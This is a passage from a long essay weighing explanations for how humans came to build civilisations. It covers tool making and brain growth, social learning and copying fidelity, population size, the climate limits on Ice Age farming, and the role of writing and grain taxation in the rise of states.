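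The later rise is probably real, since reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain a jump from seven steps to 18. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to it as something like the start of accumulation, but brains were already close to modern size by then, so Yudkowsky can cite the same date in support of his view. Even this more elaborate tool making came more than half a million years before farming. Neanderthals did it too, and Paige found no difference in complexity between their stone tools and those that *Homo sapiens* made in the same epoch. Neanderthals never farmed, but they died out about 40,000 years ago, in the middle of a glacial period, so we can't tell whether they eventually would have.

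### Did tools make brains larger?

Larger brains and tool making may each have led to the other. Key reviews several ways this could have happened, one of which starts with food. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and so does the long gut needed to digest fibrous plants. An ape that can cut up carcasses and pound roots with tools gets more energy from food that is easier to digest. It can then survive with a smaller gut and use the energy saved to support a larger brain, which helps it find or catch still better food. *Homo erectus* fits this account fairly well, with a larger brain, smaller teeth and probably a smaller gut than its predecessors.

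If good toolmakers ate better and raised more children, selection would also have favoured whatever made the skill easier to learn. Dietrich Stout, an anthropologist at Emory University, has spent years looking for the brain systems involved. His team filmed experts making Oldowan flakes and Acheulean hand axes (Emory University, 2021). They broke the films down into elementary actions and worked out the rules by which one action followed another, much as a linguist might with words (Stout and colleagues, 2021, *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior*). Making both kinds of tool involved the same basic actions, but the hand axe sequences were measurably more complex, and the Oldowan rules formed a subset of the Acheulean ones. The team also reanalysed brain scans from an earlier tool-making study to find where activity tracked this complexity.

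Training studies bear more directly on cause. Erin Hecht, Stout and colleagues scanned people as they learned to make stone tools through long practice. Key reports that people with higher scores on a scan measure of nerve fibre structure beneath part of the left frontal lobe made better Acheulean tools. Training also changed the connections between the frontal and parietal regions, which help to plan and control actions. These findings match the two things selection would need: brain differences that affect the skill, and a skill that makes demands on particular parts of the brain.

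The brain changes that come from practising tool making don't show that selection happened. Children don't inherit the effects of their parents' practice, and learning to juggle also changes the brain's wiring, though nobody thinks juggling shaped human evolution. *Paranthropus* also complicates the idea that tool making favoured larger brains. If it made Oldowan tools, as its teeth at Nyayanga suggest, it did so for over a million years without its brain growing much. Perhaps it relied on tools less, since it kept enormous chewing teeth. Tool making would then favour larger brains only in a species that already depended on it, and diet, climate and social life must have mattered too.

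If tools and brain growth strongly reinforced each other, we can't fully separate intelligence from tools as explanations. A large brain might never have been useful enough to evolve without tools, and tools might never have advanced beyond Oldowan flakes without further brain growth. But stone tools appear first in the record, in species with ape-sized brains, and most of the brain growth came afterwards. "A small change in an ape's brain" is therefore a poor description of what led to us, because the change was large, took more than 2 million years, and tools may have helped to produce it.

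### Energy as an alternative

In *The Powerful Primate*, the biologist Roland Ennos argues that humans came to dominate because they control and amplify energy better than any other animal (summarised in Next Big Idea Club's *How Energy Built Civilization, and Could Destroy It*). He thinks accounts based on intelligence miss this physical factor. Once early humans stood upright, they could put muscles from the whole body into a blow or a throw. Spears, slings and bows let them kill from further and further away. Cereal farmers in dry country later needed ploughs, kilns and irrigation machinery, and harnessed animals, water and wind to drive them. Peat and coal powered industry, and oil followed.

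Ennos is right that much technology works by getting more force to the right place, which helps explain how a rather weak ape became dangerous. But this doesn't explain where the techniques came from. A spear-thrower is a stick with a hook at one end that lengthens the hunter's arm, so the spear leaves faster. It adds no energy to the arm, and any chimpanzee is strong enough to use one. Coal lay underground for some 300 million years before anyone ran an engine on it. In both cases the energy was already available, and people had to learn how to use it.

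His own account of the Americas also suggests that a civilisation can exist with relatively little energy. He holds that gardeners who grew crops such as potatoes and manioc sustained large populations there with a simpler way of life that used less energy, and he recommends returning to it. As Childe's comparison showed, the Maya built cities without ploughs or wheeled vehicles. More energy made later empires stronger, but people built cities before they had most of it.

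## Is learning from others the decisive ability?

Someone needs to invent a technique such as the spear-thrower only once if other people then learn it. Many researchers who study human evolution think that humans stand out more for this kind of learning than for inventing. On their account, people solve hard problems mostly by learning solutions that earlier people found by chance and adding small improvements. If they are right, the change in an ape's brain that eventually led to cities was one that made it better at learning from others.

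### How culture could enlarge brains

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for this view in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Some of his evidence comes from explorers who got lost. In 1854 Isaac Strain, an American lieutenant, led a party of 27 into the forests of Panama to look for a canal route. Although they were experienced frontiersmen, they could not replace their fishhook when it broke, and they failed to make the spears and canoes that the local Cuna people used routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toxic toad. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest. Strain's men had brains as good as the Cuna's, but they had not grown up learning how to live in that forest.

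The story shows that intelligent adults in an unfamiliar place may work out little before they starve. It is weaker evidence about what intelligence can do over centuries, because the Cuna's ancestors were once strangers to the forest too, and somebody had to find out which plants were safe.

Henrich explains the growth of the human brain with a feedback loop. Suppose some early humans have a few useful techniques, such as cutting up carcasses. A child who copies these well does better than one who has to rediscover them, so selection favours children who watch closely, pick skilled people to watch and remember what they see. A population of better learners loses fewer techniques and adds more. The next generation then has more techniques worth learning, and gains more from a large brain. Childhood also gets longer, which, according to Harvard Magazine (2023), keeps the brain easy to rewire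 while young people learn what they need to know.

It is harder to explain how the loop started. A brain for copying wastes a lot of energy if nobody nearby knows anything worth copying, and nobody will know much until brains improve. Henrich's answer, which he admits is speculative, is that our ancestors came down from the trees. Life on the ground freed their hands for tools, and predators drove them into larger groups, where each had more individuals to learn from.

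*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, turned the argument into a computer simulation. Each run began with 50 groups of ten imaginary animals. A larger brain lowered an animal's chance of survival, but the animal could offset this by acquiring useful knowledge, either alone or from others. The researchers counted knowledge as cumulative if an average individual had less than one chance in a thousand of reaching the group's typical level alone. Most simulated species never reached that threshold. In those that did, individuals copied very accurately, knowledge greatly improved survival, and reproduction was not concentrated in a small minority.

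They also needed ancestors who were fairly good at learning alone, because otherwise there was little to copy. But if the ancestors were too good at it, they had no reason to start copying. Individual intelligence therefore matters even in a model built to explain the importance of culture.

How accurate copying had to be depended on how the animals learned at the start. When they all began by learning socially, culture accumulated under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85 per cent accurate. When they all began by learning alone, which is more realistic, copying had to be nearly perfect. Such thresholds interest forecasters because a small change in ability near one could have very large results. But the simulation shows only that the loop could work. Muthukrishna and his colleagues assumed that larger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge helps animals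 survive, so they could not test whether culture enlarged human brains.

### Comparing apes with children

If Henrich is right, humans should differ from apes more in learning from others than in other mental abilities. In a review of Henrich's book, Jason Collins mentions that a trained chimpanzee can often recall a briefly flashed set of numbers better than a person, and that chimpanzees settle faster than humans on the best strategy in a simple guessing game. But these examples are hand-picked, and people later did about as well as the chimpanzee after practising the number task.

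Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made a much broader comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries, along with 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but not read. All did the same 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other individuals, which took three to five hours. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each domain and for some of the tasks.

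| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Working out from a noise where food is hidden | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, though the chimpanzees were far better with the stick. On the social tasks the children scored about twice as high, with the widest gap in copying. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If a larger brain made an animal better at everything, the children should have scored higher on the physical tasks too.

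The demonstrators were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, although Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made little difference. The bigger problem is that the children also did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. The researchers accept that humans may instead be specialised for understanding causes they can't see. This could also explain the children's social scores, because other people's intentions are such causes. Social skill also isn't enough to produce technology, since dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks, though worse on physical ones, and have never developed any.

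Those tests measured how individuals responded to an experimenter. For *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave a puzzle box to whole groups and watched whether solutions spread. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children aged three and four.

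After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage and four more had reached the second. Adding a chimpanzee that the researchers had trained to open the box didn't help much. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours. Of the 35 children, 15 reached it within two and a half hours. The children told each other what to do 23 times, and 215 times they gave away stickers they had won. The chimpanzees and capuchins never voluntarily gave food away. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied what they saw others do. The same was true of only one of the eight children who never got anything out. The researchers found no sign that theft or bullying by dominant animals had held the chimpanzees back.

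Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity working together, but they had not tested whether a child could solve the puzzle box alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) later reported that children could reach the last stage without help. Solving the box therefore doesn't meet the usual definition of cumulative culture, which requires a product beyond what one person could invent. The original experiment still shows that young children share what they find far more readily than chimpanzees do. In Discover Magazine's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner agreed that humans are much better at building on one another's discoveries, but did not think the data showed that chimpanzees can't do it at all.

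### How accurately do people have to copy?

A simple calculation shows why accuracy could matter so much. Suppose one person passes a skill to one learner, who later passes it to another, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The skill dies out at the first failure, which comes on average at attempt 1/(1 − *p*). That is attempt 10 if *p* is 0.90, attempt 20 if it is 0.95, and attempt 100 if it is 0.99. With 25 years between generations, the skill lasts an average of 250, 500 or 2,500 years. A small gain in accuracy therefore gives people much more time to improve the skill before it disappears.

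Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a simulation to test whether keeping skills for longer would make culture accumulate. The simulated group started with two of ten possible basic techniques. At each of 5,000 steps, it acquired a new basic technique, modified an existing one, combined two or lost one. Useful techniques were less likely to be lost. The researchers used the rate of loss to represent how badly people copy, and did not simulate copying itself.

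When losses made up more than half of all events, culture stayed poor and sometimes vanished. It accumulated a little when losses made up exactly half and far more when they made up 40 per cent, and at still lower rates it always accumulated. The rate of loss explained 75 per cent of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture, while the rate of combination explained 30 per cent. The rate of completely new inventions had no significant effect.

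The threshold at one half is less surprising than it looks, because the four rates had to add up to one. When the loss rate was above one half, the group lost techniques faster than it could gain them by all other means together. Lewis and Laland also let the rates vary independently, and loss still mattered most. Their result about invention is less secure, because nobody in the simulation could invent a complex technique from scratch. They also acknowledge that nobody had measured how accurately any species copies, so we can't tell which side of the threshold chimpanzees or *Homo erectus* would be on.

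Some skills are also much easier to copy than others, which a single figure for accuracy doesn't show. Suppose a learner gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole technique. A technique with five steps is then copied correctly about 95 per cent of the time and lasts for about 20 attempts. One with 18 steps, the most that Paige and Perreault counted in any stone-tool sequence, is copied correctly only 83 per cent of the time and lasts for about six. For the longer technique to last for 20 attempts, learners would have to get each step right 99.7 per cent of the time.

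This makes the origin of accurate copying harder to explain. The model in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that accurate copying evolves most robustly when techniques are simple and problems are easy, even though it is most useful for complicated techniques. The paper suggests that these demanding conditions could explain why so many animals learn from one another but so few build up culture.

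Real learners can also correct their mistakes. A novice who strikes a stone at the wrong angle gets no flake and can try again. But someone who leaves out a step when removing poison from a root may notice nothing for years. Accurate copying therefore matters most where learners get little feedback. Where they get more, a learner who understands the purpose of a technique can work out a forgotten step, so the technique survives partly because people reason about it.

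### Do larger populations have better tools?

A skill also lasts longer if several people try to learn it. Suppose half of all learners fail. With one learner per generation, the skill would last two generations on average. With five who succeed or fail independently, it would last 32, because it disappears only when all five fail. A large population could therefore keep techniques that a small one would lose, even if individuals in both were equally clever.

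Henrich applied this idea to Tasmania in 2004. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they used only about two dozen types of tools, far fewer than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools and many fish bones in older layers on the island, but both disappear within the past 4,000 years or so. Henrich argued that there were too few Tasmanians to maintain all the skills their ancestors had brought.

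In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most do worse than that person, but a lucky few do better. Let α be how far a learner typically falls short and β how much learners vary. With a population of *N*, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill improves only if the second term outweighs the first, which requires *N* to exceed e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly easy skill with α/β equal to 6, about 230 people are enough. A harder skill with α/β equal to 9 needs about 4,600. These values are only illustrations, but they show how a group of a few thousand could keep simple tools while gradually losing difficult ones.

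Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 by counting fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten traditional island societies in Oceania. Larger populations tended to have more types of tool, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Harvard Magazine reports that Henrich counts this finding among the evidence for his view. But some smaller populations had more types than larger ones. Yap had 43 for fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 for 8,000. Ten societies are also a small sample for separating the effect of population from the effects of local fish, reefs and trade.

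Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged both the model and the evidence in 2016. They argued that people seldom get to copy the best practitioner in the population, and that children in many foraging societies learn mainly from their parents. If each learner copies a parent, the average change becomes −α + 0.577β, which does not depend on population size. Vaesen's team also cited comparisons of hunter-gatherers in which the number and complexity of tools had no clear relationship with population. In some of these, people had more elaborate tools where food was riskier to obtain, as in the Arctic. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because they found better food.

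Henrich, Kline and others replied that a census of one group is the wrong measure, because people learn from neighbouring groups too. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody can count how many people were in contact in the Ice Age. Laboratory studies are more favourable to Henrich. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, reports that groups are more likely to build up improvements when they are larger or only partly connected. Partial connection may help because subgroups try different solutions before they exchange them.

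If population size limited technology, that could help explain why people with modern brains used fairly simple tools for so long. They would have been able to learn and invent, but too few or too scattered to keep many difficult inventions. Vaesen and colleagues rejected this explanation of changes in the archaeological record, and the evidence from ten islands is too limited to show that they were wrong.

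### What bees and chimpanzees can learn

Researchers long treated the ability to learn from others something too difficult to invent alone as a mark of human culture. Two studies published in 2024 showed that other animals have this ability to some degree. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open and put the ball in. None of the chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned to do it.

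Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. Their box had two tabs, and a bee had to push the first aside, for no reward, before it could push the second and reach sugar water. Untrained bees never worked this out. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step as well. About a third of the bees that then foraged alongside a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without ever being rewarded for the first step.

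In both experiments a human designed the solution and trained the first animal, so the results show that bees and chimpanzees can learn things from others that they did not discover themselves, but not that they can build up such knowledge. Homing pigeons come closer to building it up. When researchers repeatedly replace the experienced bird in a flying pair with a new one, the pair's route home gets more direct over successive generations. But *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, a 2024 simulation study, reproduced this with very simple artificial agents without sophisticated communication or thought. Some researchers call the gradual improvement of one solution Type I cumulative culture, and reserve Type II for the repeated discovery and use of new natural effects, as when people went from shaping stone to melting metal.

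Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman made a similar distinction in a paper published later in 2024. They accept that animal cultures can be cumulative, but argue that human culture is distinctively open-ended. A pigeon's route can't become shorter than a straight line, so improvement soon stops. People can nest goals inside other goals without any obvious limit. They can make a tool to make another tool, or describe a plan for something that nobody has seen. Morgan and Feldman's proposal fits the animal evidence better than a division between species that accumulate culture and species that don't. It also weakens the claim that learning from others was decisive, because the capacity to represent an unlimited range of plans and goals is part of thinking in general. People use it when they are alone as well as when someone is teaching them.

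### The case for reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker had already argued in 2010 that reasoning is central to the explanation. He holds that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", a term he took from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals can improve their defences only by evolving, which takes many generations, but a person who understands how things work can devise a new trap or remove a plant's poison within a lifetime. Such knowledge is also worth sharing, because the giver keeps it. Pinker therefore thinks that reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together, each making the others more valuable. His account resembles Yudkowsky's picture of the brain as a device for searching chains of cause and effect, but gives other people a much larger role.

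Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 for a more specific difference, that animals notice regularities in what they perceive but only humans reinterpret these in terms of relations and causes they can't perceive. On this view, an ape can learn that a heavy stone cracks a nut, but it has no general idea of force that would connect the stone with a falling branch or a thrown spear. If so, better imitation alone would not have enabled apes to do engineering. The children's advantage on the hidden-cause tasks fits this proposal and Henrich's equally well.

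Henrich's side has good evidence that people often improve technology without understanding it. Many traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a dangerous deficiency disease. When researchers asked some of these cooks why, they said it was just their custom. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked students to adjust the weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each student had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two settings. The wheel got faster over chains of five students, but the later students understood its physics no better than the first.

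However, the experimenters had already built the wheel and decided which parts could move, so almost any series of attempts was likely to find something better. A person who wants to melt copper has far more things to try, and needs some idea of which are worth the fuel. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that cumulative culture depends as critically on flexible thinking as on accurate copying. Lewis and Laland's simulation is also compatible with this. Combination was the most productive source of new culture in their main results, but they combined techniques at random, whereas a real toolmaker had to see that a stone blade would be more useful on the end of a stick.

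I found no experiment that cleanly separates the two abilities, and this may be impossible in living people, because they learn much of their reasoning from others.

But both were in place long before anyone farmed, judging by the elaborate stone tools of several hundred thousand years ago. Learning from others was almost certainly necessary for civilisation, but it can't have been the last condition to be met.

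## Were farming and writing necessary?

If people could already learn from one another and reason much as we do, something else delayed the first cities. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called this delay the sapient paradox. People with modern-looking bodies and brains lived for 200,000 years or more without cities, and then settled down, farmed and built them within the last 12,000. To explain this, Renfrew separates the origin of our species in Africa, which was mainly a genetic change, from a much later phase in which culture changed quickly and genes mattered little.

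The delay is a paradox only if we expect a capable brain to get results quickly. Farming and writing are both inventions that came late. If civilisation needed either of them, people with modern brains could build a civilisation only after someone had made that invention and others had kept it going.

### Could foragers have built a city?

The first argument that farming was necessary is that foraging takes too much land to feed a city. At the density of the Kalahari San, about one person per six square kilometres, a city of 10,000 would need the wild food from 60,000 square kilometres, about twice the area of Belgium. Foragers on rich coasts lived much more densely, but even at one person per square kilometre, people would have to carry food to the city from up to 56 km away. Farmers can grow the same amount of food within a day's walk. If the crop stores well, they can also feed Childe's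 full-time specialists through the months when nothing is ripe.

About 11,000 years ago, people at Göbekli Tepe in southern Turkey put up rings of carved stone pillars, some more than five metres tall. Common Ground Research Networks' *The real roots of early city states may rip up the textbooks* describes the builders as foragers with specialised artistic and craft skills. They ground large amounts of wild cereal, but excavators have found no domesticated crops. The site shows that people could build monuments and organise a large workforce without farming, but it isn't evidence of full-time specialists or a government, and nobody thinks it was a city.

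Other foragers settled in villages. The Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean from about 14,500 years ago, harvested wild wheat and barley. The Jomon people of Japan had permanent villages and huge quantities of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but they took up serious farming only about 2,500 years ago, when rice arrived from the mainland. The Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly on fish, had a king who took tribute from dozens of towns. His capital had perhaps 1,000 people when the Spanish saw it in the sixteenth century.

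The nearest thing to a city without farming is on the coast of Peru, where people built large platform mounds about 5,000 years ago. In the 1970s Michael Moseley proposed that fishing had supported the builders. But they grew cotton for their nets, along with squash and beans, and archaeologists have since found traces of maize there too. So no clear case of a city without farming has turned up. The foragers' record suggests that the real requirement is a dense, storable food supply, which farming provided and wild food almost never did on the scale of a city.

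### Why did nobody farm in the Ice Age?

Reay attributed the timing of farming to the stable climate after the last glacial period. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) had already worked out this idea in detail in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* The Pleistocene is the epoch of repeated ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period that began 11,600 years ago.

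Richerson and his colleagues put most weight on how unstable the glacial climate was, though it was also very dry over large areas. Greenland ice cores record sharp temperature swings, often beginning or ending within decades, and sediments from many other parts of the world show similar swings. Off the coast of California, the sea temperature varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Even now, bad weather may destroy a tenth of a country's crops. They suggest that the droughts and floods that farmers now face once a century could have come once a decade.

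Foragers can cope with such a climate by eating whatever does well that year, but a farmer has to commit to a few species. Learning to live mainly on plants also takes a long time. People must find out how to remove toxins, replace the protein they used to get from meat and reorganise the year's work. The fastest known transition from light use of plants to farming villages, in the Near East, took about 4,000 years. Glacial warm spells rarely lasted that long, so the climate would have changed before people finished adapting to it.

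Low carbon dioxide also made farming harder during the last glacial period. The air then contained about 190 parts per million, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow more slowly when carbon dioxide is scarce. Lower yields would have made plant foods less attractive everywhere, including in any region with steadier weather.

Richerson and colleagues could not say whether drought, carbon dioxide or instability did most to prevent farming. The Younger Dryas partly separates these causes, because the northern climate turned cold and unstable again between about 12,900 and 11,600 years ago while carbon dioxide kept rising. The Natufians went back to a more mobile life then, and people in the region domesticated wheat and barley after the warmth returned. This fits the idea that instability mattered in its own right. But some archaeologists think that hardship in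 the Younger Dryas pushed the Natufians into their first experiments with planting. Richerson's team replies that about 15 similar swings earlier in the glacial period had led to no farming anywhere.

"Impossible" is still too strong. At Ohalo II, a camp on the Sea of Galilee, people were gathering wild cereals about 23,000 years ago, and in 2015 Ainit Snir and colleagues argued from the weeds found among the seeds that they had also tried planting some. If so, people could farm a little in the middle of the Ice Age, but the climate stopped farming from lasting or spreading. The lack of any larger finds is good evidence that Ice Age farming stayed small, because successful farming spreads widely and is hard to miss. In the Holocene, it spread from the Near East to the Atlantic in about 4,000 years.

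The last interglacial, which began about 130,000 years ago, is harder to explain. Its carbon dioxide level was higher than in the early Holocene. Some records suggest that its weather was less steady, but others show about 10,000 calm years. Richerson and his colleagues offer a second explanation, that people then were probably "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing agriculture. In saying this, they concede a good deal to the minimal-intelligence argument. Their view of early *Homo sapiens* also looks less plausible now, because archaeologists have since found shell beads more than 100,000 years old in Africa and the Near East. The cultural half is easier to defend, because the people of the last interglacial left no sign of the grindstones and nets that later foragers had.

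### Hunger, crowding and neighbours

An essay in The Conversation argues that climate can't be the only cause of farming, given those earlier warm periods, and attributes farming to the loss of large game. Hunting mammoths or wild horses yields more food for the effort than hunting small game such as rabbits, and farming means harder work, a poorer diet and a food store that attracts raiders. On this account, people farmed once they had killed off the big animals and had little choice. The best evidence comes from New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers who already knew how to farm largely gave it up when they found large flightless birds to hunt.

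The dates don't fit well elsewhere. Australia lost its giant animals about 46,000 years ago, according to the essay, but its people never took up farming before Europeans came. Africa kept most of its elephants, buffalo and antelope, yet people there domesticated sorghum and pearl millet. Scarce game probably made farming more attractive in some places, but it can't explain why farming began only in the Holocene.

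Another old explanation is that the human population grew slowly until foraging could no longer feed everyone. Richerson and his colleagues answer this with arithmetic. In the standard logistic model, a population *N* grows at a rate that falls to zero as it approaches the largest number the land can support, *K*:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

If the intrinsic growth rate *r* is 1 per cent a year and the population starts at 1 per cent of the carrying capacity *K*, it reaches 99 per cent of *K* in about 920 years. An archaeologist objected that people would have to fill up all of Asia first. Repeating the calculation for 10,000 people spreading through the entire Old World, to a density of one person per square kilometre, gives about 1,400 years. Crowding should therefore have come tens of thousands of years before farming did. Real foragers may have grown more slowly than 1 per cent a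 year, but even at a tenth of that rate they would have needed only 14,000 years.

Social barriers may have mattered more than game or crowding. Foragers commonly share food, so a family that planted a field might see its neighbours eat the harvest. In 2013 Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argued that early farming was no more productive than foraging, and that farming and private property spread only together because neither made much sense without the other. Such barriers help to explain why some people resisted farming for so long. Native Californians, for example, lived near maize growers in similar country but kept gathering acorns until Europeans arrived. But foragers presumably shared food on every continent and in every period, so these customs alone don't explain why farming began in so many places after the ice retreated.

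### Where and when farming began

Richerson's team counted about ten independent origins of farming. They treated an origin as independent if the first crops were local species and no neighbours were farming yet. The table gives rounded dates for the better-known cases. Some of these dates are earlier than those available to the team in 2001, and archaeologists still argue over where gathering ends and farming begins.

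| Region | Early crops | Approximate start (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile Crescent | wheat, barley, lentils | 11,500 |
| Mexico | squash, later maize | 10,000 |
| Lowland South America | squash, manioc | 10,000 (disputed) |
| Northern China | millet | 10,000 to 8,500 |
| Southern China | rice | 9,000 |
| New Guinea | taro, bananas | 7,000 |
| Andes | quinoa, potatoes | 7,000 to 5,000 |
| Eastern North America | squash, sunflower, goosefoot | 6,000 to 5,000 |
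| Sub-Saharan Africa | sorghum, pearl millet | 5,000 |

All nine starts of farming fall in the Holocene, which would be unlikely by chance. A rough estimate of the odds excludes the American cases, because people reached the Americas only late in the glacial period. If farming in the other five places was equally likely to begin at any time in the past 50,000 years, the chance that all five starts fell within the last 11,600 years is (11,600/50,000)⁵, or about one in 1,500. This doesn't prove that climate was responsible, because a steady growth of knowledge could also push the dates towards the present. It does make some shared cause likely and, as the case of New Guinea suggested, that cause was probably not a new mental ability.

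After the climate settled, people in the Fertile Crescent farmed almost at once, while people in Africa took more than 6,000 years, and nobody supposes that Africans were less able. A delay of several thousand years is therefore very weak evidence about intelligence, since local plants, neighbours and customs can account for it. By the same reasoning, people in the last interglacial might have been as clever as we are and still not have farmed during its 10,000 or so years of stable climate, though it would have taken some bad luck for farming to start in no region at all.

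### Cities and empires without writing

Some people think writing mattered most. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Did Human Civilization Get Off the Ground?* (2024) calls writing systems "the original Large Language Model" and says that civilisation began with them. It argues that writing moved reasoning out of individual heads and into laws and institutions, where later generations could build on it. But the essay dates that beginning to about 10,000 years ago, more than 4,000 years before anyone wrote. Farming, villages and the first towns all developed in between.

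People invented writing from scratch in at least three places: Mesopotamia by about 3300 BCE, China by about 1250 BCE and Mesoamerica in the first millennium BCE. Egyptian writing is almost as old as Mesopotamian, and scholars disagree about whether the Egyptians got the idea from Mesopotamia. The signs used in the Indus cities remain undeciphered and may not record a language. In Mesopotamia, Uruk was already a city when its officials began to write, and most of their early tablets are accounts of grain, animals and workers.

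The Inca are the clearest test of whether a civilisation can do without writing. Their empire covered about 2 million square kilometres of the Andes, according to *A Multidisciplinary Review of the Inka Imperial Resettlement Policy*. They divided it into provinces of 20,000 households and grouped taxpayers in nested units of 10 to 10,000, each with its own leader. They had cities, storehouses, roads and full-time officials, but no script. They kept records on quipus, bundles of coloured cords on which the type and position of each knot stood for a number in base ten. Some quipus may also have recorded names or stories, but nobody has shown that they could record speech in general.

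So a civilisation doesn't need writing, if writing means marks that represent language. The Inca did need some way to keep count, since a decimal system of taxpayers would be hard to run from memory. But no society has industrialised without writing, and the later growth of science is hard to imagine without it.

### Did size or record keeping come first?

*Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) calls the invention of writing "surprisingly ill understood". One reason is that early states acquired writing, taxes and large buildings at nearly the same time. With only a few independent cases, it is hard to tell which led to which.

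Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for an order in a much larger sample. They used Seshat, a database in which researchers code what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. Their sample had 285 polities in 30 regions, ranging from villages to empires, and many of the polities were observed in more than one century. Earlier researchers had reduced 51 features to nine scores, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing, texts and money.

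The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best separate the cases. The first combination captured 77 per cent of the variation and gave positive weight to all nine scores, so it works as a general measure of complexity. The second captured only 6 per cent, but it separated growth in writing, money and texts, which raised it, from growth in territory and population, which lowered it.

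As overall complexity rose, the second measure fell, then rose, then fell again. Shin's team infers that polities first grow mainly in size, then mainly in their ability to handle information, and then in size again. They call the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold in about 3600 BCE, a few centuries before Egyptians began to write. The ruling clan in Japan's Kansai region was extending its reach by 400 CE, and by 600 it had adopted Chinese script and methods of taxation.

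If this is right, societies began writing because they had grown large, and writing then helped them grow further. The researchers suggest that most societies in the Americas never grew large enough to need writing, perhaps because they had no animals that could carry people or heavy loads.

The thresholds are less solid than their names suggest. They are bends in an average curve that the team interpreted mostly by eye, and the horizontal axis includes writing and money as well as size, so crossing a threshold doesn't mean reaching a particular population. The sample also leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan, a Mexican city of perhaps 100,000 people. Shin and colleagues describe the thresholds as porous, which fits the case of the Inca, who passed the Information Threshold with a very low score on the second measure.

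### Grain, tax and the state

A farming village can have full granaries without being a state, and the first cities in the Fertile Crescent appeared about 6,000 years after the first farms. The usual explanation is that farming slowly became productive enough to leave a surplus, which rulers then taxed. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, think this gets the order wrong. In a poor farming society, extra food normally means more children, so the surplus soon disappears. They argue that the rise of states depended instead on how easily somebody else could take the crop.

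Wheat and barley ripen all at once, and farmers have to store them for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain to a distant palace. Cassava, a tropical root, is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest. Taxing grain creates the surplus. When a ruler takes part of the harvest, the farming population shrinks, so each remaining farmer has more land and produces more. The population settles at a level where there is enough for both farmers and ruler.

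To test this, the three economists compared more than 1,200 societies that ethnographers had described. Rulers may force people to grow grain, so a correlation between grain and hierarchy wouldn't show which caused the other. To get around this, the economists predicted each society's main crop from how much better its land suits cereals than roots. Societies whose land led them to grow cereals had more levels of government, while the general productivity of the land made no detectable difference. Societies that lived on roots had about as much hierarchy as those that didn't farm.

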